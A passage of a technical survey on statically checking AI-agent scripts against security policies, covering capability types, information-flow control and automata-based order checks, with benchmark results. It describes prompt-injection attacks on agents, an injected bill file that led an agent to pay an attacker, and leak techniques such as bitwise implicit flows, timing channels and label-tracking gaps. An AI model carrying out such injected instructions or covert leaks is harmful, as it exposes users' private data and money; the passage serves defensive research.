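In version C of the refund script, each element of `orders` is an `Order` and 40 is an `Int`. The `refund` tool accepts an order and a number, so the loop body passes the type check. It would also pass if `orders` held ten million orders, and the refunds would then cost the shop $400 million.

Version D also passes, because `total` starts as an `Int` and adding another `Int` to it gives an `Int`. But it would still pass without the test that keeps the total within $500. Ordinary types can establish that a script may call `refund` and with what kind of arguments, but they can't limit how much it pays in total.

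### Types with conditions

A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. For example, `{v: Int | 0 <= v && v <= 500}` contains only the whole numbers from 0 to 500.

*Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (Aebi and Furia, 2026) presents Ranger, a type system in which this range is written `[0..500]`. It suits the rewritten version D, which computes `new_total` before testing it. Once the test `new_total <= 500` succeeds, `new_total` has the narrower type, so copying it to `total` keeps `total` in range. Ranger uses the function's declared result type to guess a variable's type throughout the loop, then checks the guess. Abstract interpretation instead repeats its analysis until the result stops changing. If Ranger can't prove a bound, the programmer can write `!!` after the value to make the program check the bound at run time.

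As with intervals, this proof covers only the script's own tally. To cover the money actually paid, the type has to track that money and change with every payment. *Flux* (Lehmann, Geller and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this in Rust, which lets only one part of a program change a value at a time. If `x` has type `i32[n]`, a 32-bit integer equal to *n*, then `x += 1` changes its type to `i32[n + 1]`.

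The shop could use the same idea for a budget, with `Budget[n]` as the type of a budget with *n* dollars left. Each call to `refund` would need a budget and an amount between 0 and *n*, and would leave `Budget[n - amount]`. Version D would then compare each complaint with the money left, and the checker would only have to confirm that *n* never becomes negative.

Version C is harder because it has no such test. The checker has to infer that *n* is 500 − 40 × *i* after *i* refunds. Flux can find some such relations automatically. For example, it proves that a loop adding *k* zeros to an empty list produces a list of length *k*. But it builds invariants from a small set of templates, so it might not find one with a factor of 40.

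Bovel and colleagues' Scala prototype probably couldn't prove version C, because its built-in solver has no complete method for linear arithmetic. The researchers chose a small solver that can run at every keystroke. Checking added at most about 12% to compilation time in their tests, while Stainless, a Scala verifier that uses SMT solvers, added at least 56%. The prototype also doesn't allow a type's condition to mention variables that change, so a type can't refer to the current value of `total`.

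### Permissions as values

The budget works only if a script can't create a second one for itself. Object capabilities guarantee this, because a script in an object-capability system can perform an action only if it holds a particular value, which it can't forge. Most coding agents work differently. Their tools often have what *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls ambient authority, where naming a file is enough to act on it. The paper's own system, CapScope, keeps string names and checks every tool call against a table of permissions at run time.

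To check a script in advance, the compiler needs information about which capabilities each piece of code can use. Effect types record what a function may do besides returning a result, such as sending mail or writing a file. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala, records which capabilities a value can reach. According to Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, a function of type `String -> Int` can't retain any capability, so it is pure. A function of type `String ->{mail} Int` may use the capability `mail`, and one of type `String => Int` may use any capability.

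This is enough to protect the shop's order records. Suppose they come in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the script can work on the contents only through `map`:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]

val records: Classified[String] = readClassified("orders.txt")

records.map(text => text.length)              // accepted
records.map(text => mail.send(outsider, text)) // rejected
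```

The arrow in `f: T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. The first function measures the text, and its result stays in a wrapper. The second uses `mail`, so its type is `String ->{mail} Unit` (`Unit` means it returns nothing useful), and the compiler rejects it. Putting the call in a loop would make no difference, because a function captures every capability its body uses, no matter how many times.

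The rule also ignores conditions. The compiler would reject the function even if it called `mail.send` only in a branch that never runs. The author could avoid this false alarm by deleting the branch.

### TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT that uses this approach. An agent writes Scala code instead of making separate tool calls, and TACIT runs the code only if it compiles.

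The code has to stay within a subset of Scala called safe mode, because full Scala has features that can hide a capability from the compiler. An unchecked cast, for example, could relabel a function that sends mail as a pure one. Safe mode forbids these casts and reflection, which lets a program look up functions by name while it runs. Code can use global functions and objects only if they are safe as well. A script therefore can't reach a tool by assembling its name from pieces, the usual way around a list of banned words in Python.

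Agents get access to files, commands and websites for one block of code at a time. For example, `requestFileSystem("/data")` opens one folder for the duration of a block. Suppose the agent tries to return a function that would read a file from that folder later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("orders.txt").read()
```

The function's type would include `fs`, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the code. The types don't determine which paths the code will open inside the block. TACIT checks those at run time and refuses any path outside `/data`.

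Files in protected folders come wrapped in `Classified`. If the agent prints one, the user sees the text, but the agent gets only `Classified(****)`. The agent can also have a trusted local model summarise the text, and the summary stays wrapped. Error messages could reveal secrets too, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time.

The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines, the system that runs the code and the local model. It does not depend on the model that writes the scripts, which can be entirely hostile. The library's developers may mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features, for instance to store earlier results, but they are then responsible for checking it. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the type system underneath capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say that a proof of safe mode's guarantees is still to come.

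### How well agents work with it

To test TACIT, the researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` and once with them as plain text.

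| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No leak, classified | 100% | 100% |
| No leak, plain text | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, classified | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

The types are supposed to guarantee the result in the first row, so it mainly tests the implementation. The third row is more informative because it shows that the agents could still do their work, including summarising confidential reports they weren't allowed to see. Classified types probably didn't make Sonnet better at its tasks, though. With plain text, it often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

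Most of the plain-text leaks came in trials with hostile users. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of those 11 trials and Sonnet in 2. Injections succeeded three times, all against MiniMax.

Writing Scala didn't seem to make agents less capable. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved five fewer problems with TACIT than without it (41.7% against 43.3%). Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the scripts on τ²-bench failed to compile at first, depending on the model and domain, and the agent usually fixed them within one or two attempts.

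The researchers also ran an adapted version of AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, with two other models. Only one injection counted as a success. A user had asked for a room at one hotel, whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues reasonably argue that the types didn't fail, since the policy allowed the agent to show the reviews to the user.

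It is less clear how much pure functions contributed to the AgentDojo result. The agent's instructions for these tests include a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, and advice to put actions exactly where the agent wants them. This suggests the adapted tools could act inside `map`, perhaps because paying a bill requires reading it. If so, the main protection was that the agent never saw the injected text.

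Protection also reduced task completion in some areas. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL, a system that tracks sensitive data at run time. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1.4%.

### What the types leave open

TACIT doesn't prevent actions that are wrong but permitted. In the airline tests, the tool for compensating customers has this type:

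```
def sendCertificate(userId: String, amount: Int): String
```

A script that sends every passenger a certificate for $10,000 would compile. Odersky and colleagues chose types over full specifications because precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical. That is a fair reason for a general-purpose system, but the shop has a precise rule, the $500 limit, and could enforce it inside the `refund` capability by counting the money at run time. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding such runtime checks to capabilities, but leave this as future work.

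Capture checking also can't detect leaks through timing, because it ignores how long a loop runs. A pure function can't send mail, but it can loop for a minute if an order arrived damaged and finish at once if it didn't. Anyone who can measure how long the script takes can then tell whether the order was damaged. Looping forever instead of for a minute would leak the same fact, and capture checking would miss that too.

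A third problem is external commands, because Scala's rules don't apply to other programs that a script starts. If a script may start them, the protection is only as good as the list of allowed commands, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

### LACUNA

TACIT checks a complete script before it runs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a paper by many of the same researchers, extend the idea to programs that ask a model for more code while they are running. A programmer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type `T`. When the program reaches that point, a model writes the code, and the compiler checks it as if the programmer had typed it there. For instance, the shop could ask for a decision on each complaint:

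```
val amounts: List[Int] =
  complaints.map(c => agent[Int](s"Decide the refund for: ${c.text}"))
```

The model may write different code for every complaint, and none of that code exists when the shop compiles the program. But every piece must produce an `Int`, so the surrounding loop only needs to be checked once. The new code can also call `agent`, and the same rule applies at every level.

The code can use only the tools and data available where the call appears. If the shop doesn't provide the `refund` capability there, the model can propose refund amounts but can't pay them. The shop can then add up the proposed amounts and compare the total with the limit before paying any of them.

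The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the model writes code that refunds $40 and then returns the text "done" instead of a number. In Python, the customer would get the money before anyone noticed the mistake. LACUNA rejects the code before it runs and sends the compiler's error message to the model so it can try again. A failure during the run, such as a lost connection, can still leave the job half done.

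LACUNA also makes classified data easier to use. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function it passes to `map` without seeing the data. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model to write further code once the data is available. The compiler checks the new code in the same pure context, so that code can't send the data anywhere either.

This flexibility seems to make tasks harder for the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two results as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code in the retail tasks, far more than in TACIT's tests. In the telecom tasks, it rejected 89% of the code from a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both models ran with reasoning turned off and had one attempt per task, so stronger models would probably do better.

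LACUNA was also slightly less secure on AgentDojo. Eight of 1,898 injections succeeded, compared with one for TACIT on the same two models. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker may still get the model to misuse a capability that the task legitimately needs. The compiler enforces whatever permissions the developer grants, but it can't check whether they are broader than the task requires.

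The types also do not ensure that a program ends. Code that keeps calling `agent` could run forever, so LACUNA has an optional limit on how deeply the calls may nest.

Zhao and colleagues propose refinement types as the next step. The shop could then require a list of amounts totaling at most $500, and the compiler would reject any code unless it could prove that the code produces such a list. They cite work by Bovel and colleagues as a way to do this in Scala, and suggest leaving the proofs to a verifier such as Lean or Stainless.

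## Information leaks through branches and loops

TACIT protects the shop's order records by letting a script process them only with functions that have no side effects. But a refund script has to act on the records, because the refund depends on whether the order arrived damaged. Under the mail policy, order records must not influence mail sent outside the company, so the checker has to trace where the information goes.

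### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, distinguished two kinds of flow. In an explicit flow, the script copies or transforms data, as in `send_email(outsider, order.address)`. In an implicit flow, the data determines which operations the script performs:

```
if order.damaged:
    send_email(outsider, "Thank you.")
else:
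    send_email(outsider, "Many thanks.")
```

Neither message contains anything from the order record, but a recipient who knows the script can tell from the wording whether the order arrived damaged, so the script leaks one bit of information.

A loop can leak more. If a script goes through ten orders and sends "Thank you." for each damaged one, the number of messages reveals the number of damaged orders. A loop can even leak a customer's ten-digit phone number:

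```
for bit in range(34):
    if (order.phone >> bit) % 2 == 1:
        send_email(outsider, str(bit))
```

Each round tests one binary digit of the phone number, and 34 binary digits can represent any ten-digit number. The messages contain only positions between 0 and 33, but the recipient can reconstruct the number from them.

The property that rules out such leaks is called noninterference. Write out(*S*, *p*, *r*) for the mail that outsiders receive when script *S* runs with public inputs *p* and order records *r*. The script satisfies noninterference if, for all *p*, *r* and *r*′,

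out(*S*, *p*, *r*) = out(*S*, *p*, *r*′) whenever both runs finish.

In other words, changing the secret must not change what an outsider sees. Checking this directly would mean comparing every pair of runs.

### A rule that checks each line once

Denning and Denning found a rule that a compiler can apply in one pass. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned it into a type system and proved that every program it accepts satisfies noninterference. Every variable has a fixed label, secret or public. Later systems often add a program-counter label, which records whether secret data influenced the script's decision to reach the current line. For the shop, the rules are:

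- An expression is secret if it contains a secret variable. Otherwise it is public.
- The program-counter label starts as public and becomes secret inside any branch or loop with a secret test. After the branch or loop, it returns to its previous value.
- A script may change a public variable or send mail outside only if the data and the program-counter label are both public.

The checker rejects the script with the two thank-you messages as follows:

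1. `order` comes from `fetch_orders`, so its label is secret.
2. The test `order.damaged` contains a secret variable, so the test is secret.
3. The program-counter label therefore becomes secret in both branches.
4. The text "Thank you." is a constant, so it is public. The outsider's address is public too.
5. Sending mail outside also requires a public program-counter label. Here it is secret, so the checker rejects the script.

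The same rules apply to loops, and the checker looks at the body only once, as with other types. The proof by Volpano and colleagues shows why this is enough. If the test is public, two runs that differ only in secrets get the same result from it each time, so they repeat the loop the same number of times. If the test is secret, the body can't change anything public, so an outsider can't see how many times it ran. Snelting and Wasserrab (2008), in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*, machine-checked the noninterference theorem for a simple language with `while` loops.

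### When stopping reveals the secret

The theorem covers only runs that finish, which leaves a gap:

```
while order.damaged:
    pass                       # run forever
send_email(outsider, "all done")
```

The rules accept this script because the loop body does nothing and the program-counter label is public again when the script sends the message. But the message arrives only if the order wasn't damaged. A guarantee that allows this kind of leak is called termination-insensitive.

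The gap can leak more than one bit if the script produces output before it stops. In an example from Denning and Denning, a loop repeatedly adds a secret number to a sum and writes each round's number to a public file. The program stops with an error when the sum exceeds the largest number the computer can store. If that limit is 2,147,483,647 and the last round in the file is 21,474,836, the secret number is about 100. Denning and Denning proposed turning off such errors unless the program declares how it will handle them, so that the checker can include the handling code in its analysis.

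Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a stricter rule, developed for programs with several threads. A script may not change anything public after a step whose running time depends on a secret. It would reject the endless loop above, but it would also reject a script that goes through all the order records and then sends "all done" to an outside address.

If a language guarantees that every script ends, as Starlark does, its scripts can still leak information through timing. Smith gives an example program whose two branches do the same amount of work. On one server, it still took twice as long when the secret was zero, because of how the processor stored recently used data. Denning and Denning did not analyze running time or power consumption.

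### False alarms and declassification

The rule also rejects harmless scripts:

```
if order.damaged:
    refund(order, 40)
    send_email(outsider, "all done")
else:
    send_email(outsider, "all done")
```

The outsider gets the same message in both cases, but the checker flags the script because it sends mail inside a branch that tests a secret. Moving the message below the conditional avoids this false alarm. As with the shop's other policies, no checker can avoid all false alarms without missing some violations.

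A harder problem is that noninterference forbids some things the shop wants to do, such as sending an outside address a refund confirmation that depends on an order record. In two similar cases from Smith, a password checker reveals something about the password whenever it rejects a guess, and published census totals depend on private answers. Smith considers this strictness one reason information-flow analysis had seen little practical use.

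The usual remedy is declassification, an explicit step that relabels secret data as public. This is reasonable when a trusted programmer writes the step, but a hostile script could declassify the phone number and send it. Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem no longer holds in a language that lets programs relabel data this way.

The shop should therefore let trusted tools, not scripts, declassify data. For example, `send_receipt(order)` could send a fixed text to the customer who placed the order. A script could still leak a little information by choosing whether to send a receipt to an accomplice among the customers.

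### Taint rules

Many tools look only for explicit flows. A taint rule lists sources of sensitive data and sinks that the data must not reach, and the tool follows the data from one to the other. In Meijer's policy for the inbox example, the source is the result of the tool that fetches mail, and the sink is the `body` argument of `send_email` when the recipient is outside the company. An existing tool such as CodeQL can search a workflow for a path between them.

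This rule catches a workflow that forwards a summary of the inbox. A similar rule for order records would miss the two thank-you messages, because no data from the record reaches either body. It would also miss a script that put the phone number into the recipient's address, since the rule covers only the body.

How much a taint rule misses depends on the language. Meijer's example workflows are plain lists of steps, so they have no branches that could leak information. If the language has conditionals, anyone who influences the script can get around the rule with one `if`, and can then use a loop to send a whole record.

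Some systems for AI agents accept this limitation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that tracks tainted data at run time. For secrets, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference because it ignores leaks through branches.

Taint rules work better when an attacker needs to get particular text to a particular place. *Argus* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) studied GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test software automatically. A workflow may run whenever someone reports a problem with the software. If it inserts the report's text into a shell command, a stranger may be able to run commands on the machine. Argus therefore treats any text outsiders can write as a source, and every command as a sink.

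In one workflow, the text of a report passed through a component, called an Action, that replaced double quotation marks with hyphens, and then went into a shell command. The replacement didn't make the text safe, because the shell runs anything inside `$(...)`. To find this bug, Argus had to follow the text through the Action, which came from another project. Argus analyses Actions in advance and stores a summary of which inputs reach which outputs.

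Argus raised alerts on 27,465 of 2,778,483 workflows. The researchers checked 5,643 of these by hand and confirmed 5,298 (94%). Attackers could have used 4,307 of them to compromise the project's repository. In a direct comparison, Argus found seven times as many vulnerabilities as two scanners that look for patterns in the text.

Argus ignores `if` conditions that might block an attack, which caused some of its false alarms. It also can't analyse Actions packaged as Docker containers, about 30% of the total, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove that a workflow is safe. Ignoring implicit flows probably matters less here than for the mail policy, because choosing between two fixed commands rarely gives an attacker control of a machine.

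### Labels that change at run time

A system can also attach labels to values while the script runs. This seems more precise, because the system knows which branch the script took, but information can also leak through the branch it didn't take. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found such a leak in CaMeL, which labels values in this way. Adapted to the shop, it looks like this:

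```
fine = True
signal = True
if order.damaged:
    fine = False
if fine:
    signal = False
if signal:
    send_email(outsider, "all done")
```

CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the script assigns to it. If the order arrived damaged, `fine` becomes false and secret. The script then skips `signal = False`, so `signal` stays true and public, and CaMeL allows the message. If the order wasn't damaged, the script skips `fine = False`, so `fine` stays public. The script then sets `signal` to false and sends nothing. The outsider can therefore tell whether the order was damaged by whether the message arrives.

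The static rule catches this leak because it examines assignments on both branches. `fine` must be secret because its value changes inside a branch with a secret test. `signal` must then be secret for the same reason, so the script can't use it to decide whether to send mail outside.

### Language-based agent control

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova combine types with run-time labels in *Language-Based Agent Control*. In their system, Elba, an agent writes programs in Haskell, a language with effect types. As in LACUNA, every request for code has a type, and the agent's program runs only if it has that type.

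The researchers prove that any property the types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof does not assume that the model is well behaved. It works because Elba checks every piece of generated code before running it.

Elba uses an existing Haskell library, LIO, to control information flow. The types ensure that a program can reach the outside world only through LIO, but LIO checks the labels at run time. It keeps one current label for the whole computation, which covers everything the program has read so far. If a program downloads a page from an untrusted website and then tries to write to a place reserved for trusted data, LIO stops it with an error. This happens regardless of which variables or branches the program used, because the label covers the whole computation.

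The guarantee therefore depends partly on checks at run time, so a program can pass the type check and still stop halfway through, after some of its actions have taken effect.

A single label for the whole program would soon block most work, so LIO can run part of the program separately. That part can read untrusted data and return a sealed result, and the main program's label doesn't change until the program opens the result.

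Zhou and colleagues tested Elba on the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests that TACIT's developers also used. All four models resisted every injection even without the policy, so these tests couldn't show whether the policy helped. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case. Whenever an agent received data containing an injection, they removed its original task and gave it only the data as its instructions. Each model faced 735 injections.

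| Model | Injections resisted without policy | Injections resisted with policy | Tasks completed without policy | Tasks completed with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With the policy, Elba stopped every injection, even though the agents were following the attacker's instructions. However, the models completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks with the policy, compared with 67% to 76% without it. The policy also blocked legitimate work when there was no attack, because some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. In those tests, the models completed 8 to 10 of 21 tasks with the policy and 14 to 18 without it.

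### A noninterference proof for agents

LLMbda, a small programming language designed by Garby and colleagues, comes with a stronger proof. It treats conversations with a model as part of the program. Every value and every conversation has a label. If the model has read secret data, any code it then writes runs with a secret program-counter label. To prevent leaks like the one in CaMeL, LLMbda stops a run before it can add to a public conversation inside a branch whose condition is secret.

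Garby and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove noninterference for every LLMbda program, including programs that run code written by a model. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the theorem compares probabilities instead of single outputs. Suppose two inputs differ only in secrets. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that the two runs never finish, the statistical distance between what an outsider sees in them is at most

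(*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2.

Statistical distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes. If 2% of runs with one set of records and 4% of runs with another never finish, the distance is at most 0.03. If all runs finish, it is zero.

A run that LLMbda stops for breaking a policy counts as unfinished, so the stop can reveal information. This becomes serious if a loop outside the protected system keeps restarting the script, as CaMeL's retry loop does in ordinary Python. An attacker who observes whether each attempt is stopped could learn a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues wrote their agent's retry loop in LLMbda, so that labels carry over from one attempt to the next. The agent first tries its code in a simulated world with trusted data, and sees real data only once the code works there.

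The proof depends on several assumptions:

- All data sources and tools are part of the LLMbda program. Garby and colleagues consider this a limitation, because real tools are outside it.
- The developer has labelled the sources correctly and placed checks at every sensitive action.
- The model's replies follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation. The researchers need this to connect the program that calls the model with the theorem.

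The theorem also concerns final results, so it doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

LLMbda has an operation called `endorse`, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that it can't leak secrets, but it can let an attacker influence what the agent does. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file and paid the attacker.

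About two thirds of the attacks would probably have failed without any labels, because the agent writes its plan before reading untrusted data and the plan contained no step the attacker could use. On the two models tested without `endorse`, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, it completed 30 of 48 ordinary runs instead of 36.

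## Policies about the order of actions

Under the shop's third policy, a script may refund an order only after approving that same order. To verify this, a checker mostly needs to track which tools the script calls and in what sequence. It can ignore the amounts and almost everything in the order records, which makes loops much easier to handle.

### An automaton for approvals

Schneider specifies policies about the order of actions with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a transition function, which gives the next state for each action the program takes. It reads the actions one by one and rejects the run at the first action for which the current state has no transition. One of his examples bans sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The "file read" state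 has no transition for sending, so the automaton rejects the run if the program then tries to send a message.

The shop's automaton is easier to follow with an explicit error state. Pick any order and call it X. The automaton ignores calls about other orders:

| Current state | After `approve(X)` | After `refund(X, ...)` |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Error |
| Approved | Approved | Approved |
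| Error | Error | Error |

A script obeys the policy if no run leads to Error, whichever order X is. An automaton that didn't distinguish between orders would accept a script that approves order 17 and then refunds order 42.

The shop also has to decide whether one approval covers several refunds on the same order. In this table it does. To require a new approval for each refund, the shop would change the table so that `refund` leads from Approved back to Waiting.

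### Searching the graph

Running the automaton alongside a script gives a runtime monitor. To check the script beforehand, the checker reduces it to a control-flow graph, which records the places in the script and which place can follow which. For version D, the graph is:

```
top of loop  ->  test, end
test         ->  approve, top of loop
approve      ->  refund
refund       ->  top of loop
```

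The graph shows the loop as a cycle and leaves out the amounts and the number of complaints. An iteration for an order other than X doesn't change the automaton's state, so the checker can treat it as a step from the top of the loop directly back to the top. In an iteration for X, both calls concern X, because the script doesn't change `complaint` between them.

The checker now combines the graph with the automaton. Each state of this product is a pair, made up of a place in the script and the automaton's state on arrival there. The search starts at the top of the loop in Waiting:

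| Pair | Next pairs |
|---|---|
| Top, Waiting | Test, Waiting; End, Waiting |
| Test, Waiting | Approve, Waiting; Top, Waiting |
| Approve, Waiting | Refund, Approved |
| Refund, Approved | Top, Approved |
| Top, Approved | Test, Approved; End, Approved |
| Test, Approved | Approve, Approved; Top, Approved |
| Approve, Approved | Refund, Approved |

The last row leads only to a pair the checker has already explored, so the search ends. None of the nine pairs it reached contains Error. Version D therefore obeys the policy for any number of complaints.

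The search must end because there are only 15 pairs (5 nodes × 3 states) and the checker explores each one at most once. In general, a graph with *n* nodes and an automaton with *q* states give at most *n* × *q* pairs, however often a loop runs. The search also produces a loop invariant, which is that the automaton is in Waiting or Approved at the top of every round.

If someone swapped the two calls in version D, the search would reach `refund` in Waiting and then move to Error. The route to Error shows that a single complaint that passes the test is enough to break the policy.

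*MOPS* (Chen and Wagner) used this method to check security-relevant software. It modelled the program as a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the graph so that the checker can match each function return with the call that led to it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to the Python plans that agents write for CaMeL. It treats each loop as a free choice between another iteration and exiting, and passes the resulting graph to an existing model checker, nuXmv, before the agent calls any tool. If nuXmv finds a violation, the agent's model receives a description of the path that led to it and tries to repair the plan.

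### What the graph leaves out

Because the graph has no data, it can contain routes that no run takes:

```
if order.damaged:
    approve(order)
if order.damaged:
    refund(order, 40)
```

One path through the graph skips the first call and makes the second. No run can follow that path, since both tests have the same result, but the checker rejects the script anyway. Putting both calls under one `if` removes the false alarm. Nikolaou and colleagues accept such errors because a false alarm often requires only one round of repair.

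One comparison of a static checker with CaMeL's run-time checks used 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. In 22 cases, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The two agreed on 59 of the other 75. Nine plans passed only the static check, and seven passed only with CaMeL. The static checker probably rejected some of those seven wrongly, because it treats data as untrusted whenever it can't tell whether the data is trusted. The policies were mainly about trusted and untrusted data, so the comparison gives little information about rules on the order of calls.

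Counting is possible but needs more states. For "at most three refunds", the automaton needs a state for each number from zero to three, plus Error. This automaton would correctly reject version D, which can pay four small complaints. Version C obeys the rule "at most ten refunds", but the graph doesn't record that `fetch_orders` returns at most ten orders, so the search goes round the loop an eleventh time and reaches Error. Adding a round counter to the graph would solve this, but the graph would then need a separate copy of the loop for each value of the counter.

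The $500 limit doesn't fit without further abstraction. Schneider points out that a policy about a running sum can need a state that grows without bound. The shop's limit stops this growth because every total above $500 can share one error state. If amounts are in whole cents, 50,001 other states would be enough. But the graph of version D has no amounts, so the checker can't rule out a first refund of $501. To prove the limit, the checker would have to restore some of the data, such as the invariant that `total` equals the money paid and never exceeds 500.

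When a policy combines several rules, the checker can search for violations of each rule separately, because a run breaks the policy exactly when it breaks at least one of them. This avoids building a single automaton for all the rules, which could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states for ten three-state rules.

Some rules about order also depend on what the calls return. In the airline policy that He and colleagues formalised, a script may cancel a booking only if an earlier check on that booking returned true, and the refund amount must come from a lookup of the same booking. Their verifier logs every call with its inputs and result, and records which results influenced each variable. These records are far more precise than a three-state automaton, but in a loop the log could grow without limit, which is probably one reason their system rejects plans with cycles. *Sapien* (2026) describes patterns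 that can store a value from one call and compare it with a value from a later call, but it applies them while the agent runs.

### What must eventually happen

"Approval precedes every refund" is a safety property, meaning that a violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. In Schneider's notation, let *G* be the set of permitted runs and σ[..*i*] the first *i* steps of a run σ. Then *G* is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in *G*, there is some *i* such that

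σ[..*i*]τ is not in *G*, for every continuation τ.

No finite part of a run can prove a violation of the policy "approval is eventually given", because however long a customer has waited, the next step might be the approval. This kind of policy is called a liveness property. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has received payment. An automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. A deadline such as "within ten steps" turns the requirement into a safety property, which an automaton can track by counting steps.

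A static checker can handle liveness without a deadline because it has the whole graph. It looks for a route that ends, or goes round a cycle forever, without the required action. Tools usually express such rules in temporal logic, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the dominant specification language for verifying agents. One rule from Nikolaou and colleagues concerns an agent that handles security alerts:

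AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate)).

Here A means "on every path", G means "always" and F means "eventually". If the agent opens a ticket, it must later resolve it or pass it on, whichever path it takes. The researchers wrote seven rules of various kinds and, for each rule, an unsafe variant of the same safe plan. Their checker caught all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, since they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. The safe plan was a list of eight calls without branches or loops, so the experiment didn't test how well the method handles loops.

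Loops make liveness policies harder to check. Suppose version C sent the manager a summary after its loop. The script would always reach the summary, because it handles at most ten orders. But its graph has a path that goes round the loop forever and never reaches it. The checker will report a violation unless it assumes that every loop ends. This assumption is safe in Starlark, but it needs a separate proof in a language with `while`.

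### Agentproof

Many developers define an agent's steps as a graph instead of writing a script. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs from four agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Its tool labels each node, for example as a tool call, a model call or a human review. It then runs six checks on the graph's structure. To check each rule about order, it searches the product of the graph and an automaton that represents the rule.

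In one example, an email assistant sorts incoming messages by urgency. The developer adds a drafting step for normal messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those replies never go out. Agentproof reports the dead end and the steps that lead to it. Testing would reveal the mistake only if a test included a normal message.

Agentproof's rule language can't refer to earlier events, so it can't directly express "approval precedes every refund". The nearest equivalent is a structural check that deletes all human-review nodes and searches the graph again. If the search can still reach the refund node, some route avoids human review. This works for graphs with cycles, but one review before a loop would satisfy the check for every refund inside it.

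Xavier and colleagues list the rule `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve` under the name "Deploy approval". By their definition, an agent breaks this rule only if it deploys a second time before getting approval, so the agent may deploy first and get approval afterwards, or deploy once without ever getting it.

The researchers tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects, such as dead ends or an exit the agent could never reach. Ten lacked a human step that the policy required, though not every workflow needs one. This check had a reported precision of 0.75 with one false alarm, which implies only three clear violations and leaves six findings that the researchers considered arguable.

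Structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, excluding the product search. That search explored at most 24 pairs in the real tests. It should also be fast on larger workflows, because its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph for a given rule.

The benchmark is small and was built to contain typical mistakes, so it supports the claim that the tool can find such mistakes but, as Xavier and colleagues acknowledge, can't show how common they are in deployed agents. The researchers also didn't measure how many false alarms come from impossible routes. The product search misses no violation if the extracted graph is right, but extraction can go wrong. In LangGraph, the tool recognises a human step by looking for words such as "human" in the step's name, so a step called `human_readable_summary` would presumably count as a review.

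### ETAS

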